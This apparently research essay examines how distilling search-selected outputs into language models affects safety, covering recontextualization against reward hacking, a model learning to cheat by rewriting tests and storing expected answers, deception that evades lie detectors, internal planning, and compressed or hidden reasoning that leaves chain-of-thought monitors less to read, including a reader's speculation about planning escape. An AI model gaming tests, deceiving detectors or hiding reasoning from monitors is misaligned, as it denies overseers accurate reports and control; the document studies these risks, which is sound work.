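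That general instruction worked better than one describing the specific trick for each task, so developers may not have to predict exactly how a selector will fail. Needing to predict this would be a serious limitation.

Another test trained Llama 3.1-8B with a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The reward was based on scores of 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for an honest answer and −1 for a lie it caught. An average lie would therefore score 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1, or −0.1, which is less than an honest answer. But a model that learned which lies escape the detector could score 2 every time. Recontextualization reduced deception compared with ordinary training and produced better answers by the true standard.

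With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training did slightly better. It cut the share of deceptive answers from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization cut it to 6.0%. A developer who doesn't know how good the detector is would give up little by using recontextualization.

The 2026 ICML version of Azarbal and colleagues' paper adds that the method keeps models from learning to flatter users or overwrite the functions that evaluate them. However, some models became slightly worse at following instructions, perhaps because training showed them ignoring the prompt. The method may also weaken over a long training run if the model starts behaving the same way under both prompts. The researchers had not seen this happen, but the risk matters for a developer who plans many rounds of training.

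Inoculation prompting, a close relative of recontextualization, adds a request for bad behavior to the prompts of an existing dataset. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) lists it, along with training on good examples, among the fixes that suppress misalignment on standard tests. Misbehavior can return under unusual prompts after training on good examples, so developers should test recontextualized models under unusual prompts too. Azarbal and colleagues did some of this testing and found that their models hacked less than ordinarily trained ones even when the prompt encouraged hacking.

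### What distillation can leave behind

Distillation can also remove dangerous abilities. When developers try to make a model unlearn one, it usually stays in the weights, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a new network with random weights on the outputs of a model that had gone through unlearning. The new network learned the desired behavior but not the hidden ability. The researchers also developed a version that uses less compute by starting from a partly randomized copy of the old model. They tested it on small language and arithmetic tasks, so it may work less well on a large general model.

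This works because a model's outputs reflect only what it does, while its weights also encode what it could do. A student trained from scratch on selected outputs therefore cannot learn a tendency that never affected them, including a hidden goal that has not influenced the outputs so far.

Most training on selected outputs gives up this benefit because it continues from the existing weights, as BOND does. DeepSeek came closer to keeping it by distilling into its original base model. This discards any change that reinforcement learning made to the weights, unless the change affected the 800,000 examples. It doesn't protect against bad habits in the examples, and the base model keeps the abilities it already had.

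### Do networks trained on search learn to search?

A network trained to predict which move a search will choose might learn to carry out part of the search itself.

The rating of Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess player does not show whether its network searches internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues found good evidence that a different chess network looks ahead. They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, which learns from its own search in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, with the external search switched off. In positions with a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. When the researchers disturbed the activity on squares involved in future moves, the network became unusually likely to miss the right first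 move.

Leela's network therefore looks ahead, at least along one promising line. The search that trained it does much more, comparing many lines.

Such a limit makes sense. Human programmers often choose search because it lets them write a short program without knowing what the solution looks like. Training instead favors whatever gets the best results from a fixed amount of computation, and search uses computation that could go into learned rules of thumb. To repeat AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations in one pass, a network would have to run each of them with 1/1,600 of its computation. It seems more likely that a network would use rules of thumb to narrow the options to a few and look a short way ahead among those.

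Networks can also learn to plan without imitating search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examines a network that learned from reward alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Some pushes make a level impossible to finish, so planning helps. The researchers could read the routes of future pushes from the network's internal activity. The network built these routes over several internal steps, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. By writing a different route into the activity, the researchers could steer the network along it.

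Language models plan too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been fine-tuned, but training on prediction alone also favors planning, because a model predicts the middle of a line better if it anticipates the rhyme.

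More recent models do better on tasks that seem to require planning, even when they have to answer immediately. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, researchers compared two OpenAI models that had to give each of these answers as a single token, with no written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London (rearranging balls on pegs) | 37% | 70% |
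| ARC-AGI-2 (visual pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

We can't tell from these scores how Astra finds its answers, and a network can solve many chess puzzles by recognizing patterns. But together with the evidence from inside smaller networks, the scores make it unsafe to assume that a model does no search just because its developers put the search outside the network.

When the training data include the search itself, there is little doubt that the network learns to search, though this search is at least visible in its output. The chess network that Schultz and colleagues trained on written search trees learned to write such trees, and a language model trained on transcripts of problem-solving learns to try things and check them in text.

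### Looking ahead without wanting anything

A learned optimizer needs an internal objective as well as the ability to plan, and evidence that a network looks ahead isn't enough to identify such an objective. Claude 3.5 Haiku looks ahead to the end of a line of verse because that helps it write the line. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it would take other steps to produce rhymes.

One round of supervised training on selected outputs creates little pressure for a network to acquire a goal of its own. The training still scores each word against a fixed text, so it penalizes any bias that makes the prediction worse, as porby argued for ordinary predictors. A network can learn what a selector tends to choose without having the goal of being chosen. This protection weakens over many rounds because each new dataset comes from the previous model. Whatever helped that model's outputs get selected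 becomes more common, and the process approaches reinforcement learning on the selector's score.

To find out which goal a network is planning toward, researchers can change the situation so that different possible goals call for different actions, as in the maze with blue doors and red furniture. In the puzzle experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to cheat by rewriting the test. Khalifa and colleagues then changed the situation by giving it ordinary programming problems from a standard benchmark, where it could see some of the tests. Of its programs that passed those tests, 38% cheated, mostly by storing the expected answers. Before any of this training, the figure was 3%.

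The model had therefore learned something more general than one trick, which Khalifa and colleagues describe as a disposition to exploit whatever measure is in use. They stress that this requires no hidden agenda. The disposition is still quite different from a goal that extends beyond the task, such as staying switched on. But a model that has it becomes more dangerous as it gets better at planning, whether or not it counts as a goal.

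### What disappears from the record

External search leaves a record that people can examine. With GenCorrect, for example, an engineer can see which programs failed to compile, which ones lost and what score each submission received. After distillation, the model answers a new problem with a single program. The developer may still have records of the searches that produced the training data, but has no such record for the new answer.

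Rejected candidates are often more informative than the selected one. On the hard programming task, for example, 1,000 samples contained one real solution and five programs that stored the expected answers. Anyone who reads the six programs that passed can see that the task encourages cheating and that the tests are too weak. A user of the distilled model sees only one program that passes. Drawing more samples helps less than it would have before training, because training moved the model toward the kind of output the selector chose.

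Developers also clean the transcripts they train on. Khalifa and colleagues dropped the attempts that failed the tests, and they never had access to o4-mini's full reasoning. A developer who wants a faster model may also cut the dead ends out of successful attempts. Reviewers of the data then can't see which shortcuts the model considered, although the experiment with GPT-4o-mini suggests they should look for these. Cutting these passages might prevent the model from learning them, or might teach it to consider shortcuts without writing about them.

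Training can move a model's reasoning out of the text it writes. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a very small language model, to multiply numbers by writing out the steps, then removed the steps from the training data a few at a time. The resulting model could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. Training on answers alone from the beginning had failed for numbers longer than four digits, so the model needed the written steps to learn the method.

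### How much models do without writing it down

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measured how much models can do without a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The measure, based on 43 sets of tasks, was how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

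GPT-6 Astra went well beyond that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Before Astra, the researchers' median forecast was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

The exact figure is doubtful because the tasks were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that it would fail all of them. Without this assumption, their estimate for tasks with one-token answers rises from 19 minutes to two and a half hours, with a huge margin of error. One reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail such tasks, and concluded only that the figure is probably above 8 minutes. Astra's abilities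 are also very uneven. It correctly answered every question in a set on causal reasoning but solved only 15% of a set of KenKen number puzzles.

In another experiment, the researchers added a meaningless list of numbers, counting up from 1, to the end of each question. With 500 of these numbers, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points from 77%. The list contains no reasoning for a monitor to read, but it lets the network do more computation before it answers.

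Even when models write down their reasoning, monitors can have less to read. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found Astra writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than Sol, another OpenAI model, and is therefore harder to monitor.

Readers disagreed about how dangerous this is. One thought that even four minutes of hidden planning would let a model consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help it explore. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for ambitious long-term plans if companies use good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning.

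None of these measurements isolates the effect of distillation. Astra may reason better internally because it is larger, or because of another change in its training. The multiplication experiment shows that training on cleaned transcripts can improve internal reasoning. To measure how large this effect is in a modern model, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same solutions, one with the dead ends and one without, and compare how well each solves problems without writing out its reasoning.

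Developers can preserve part of the record by archiving every candidate with its prompt and verdict. They can also train on complete transcripts, so that the model keeps writing out its failed attempts. Each answer then takes more compute, though the main reason for distilling is to reduce it.

### The benefits before and after distillation

The table applies the evidence to the three benefits that proponents claim for external selection. It assumes that the developer starts with a predictor and uses the same selector in all M rounds.

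| Claimed benefit | No distillation | One round of best-of-N | Many rounds of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has no goals of its own | Selection adds none, because the weights don't change | Mostly survives if the data are sound, but a few cheats or a bad prompt can plant a tendency that later training amplifies | Weak, because training approaches reinforcement learning on the selector's score |
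| Selection can't make rare bad outputs common | Guaranteed: at most N times as likely | Roughly the same limit, if the trained model closely matches the selected outputs | Lost: up to N^M times as likely, even with perfect distillation |
| People can inspect the selection | Yes, for every answer, though a trained selector's reasons stay hidden | Only in the training records, with no candidates to compare for a new answer | Only in the records of every round, while more of the reasoning may move inside the network |
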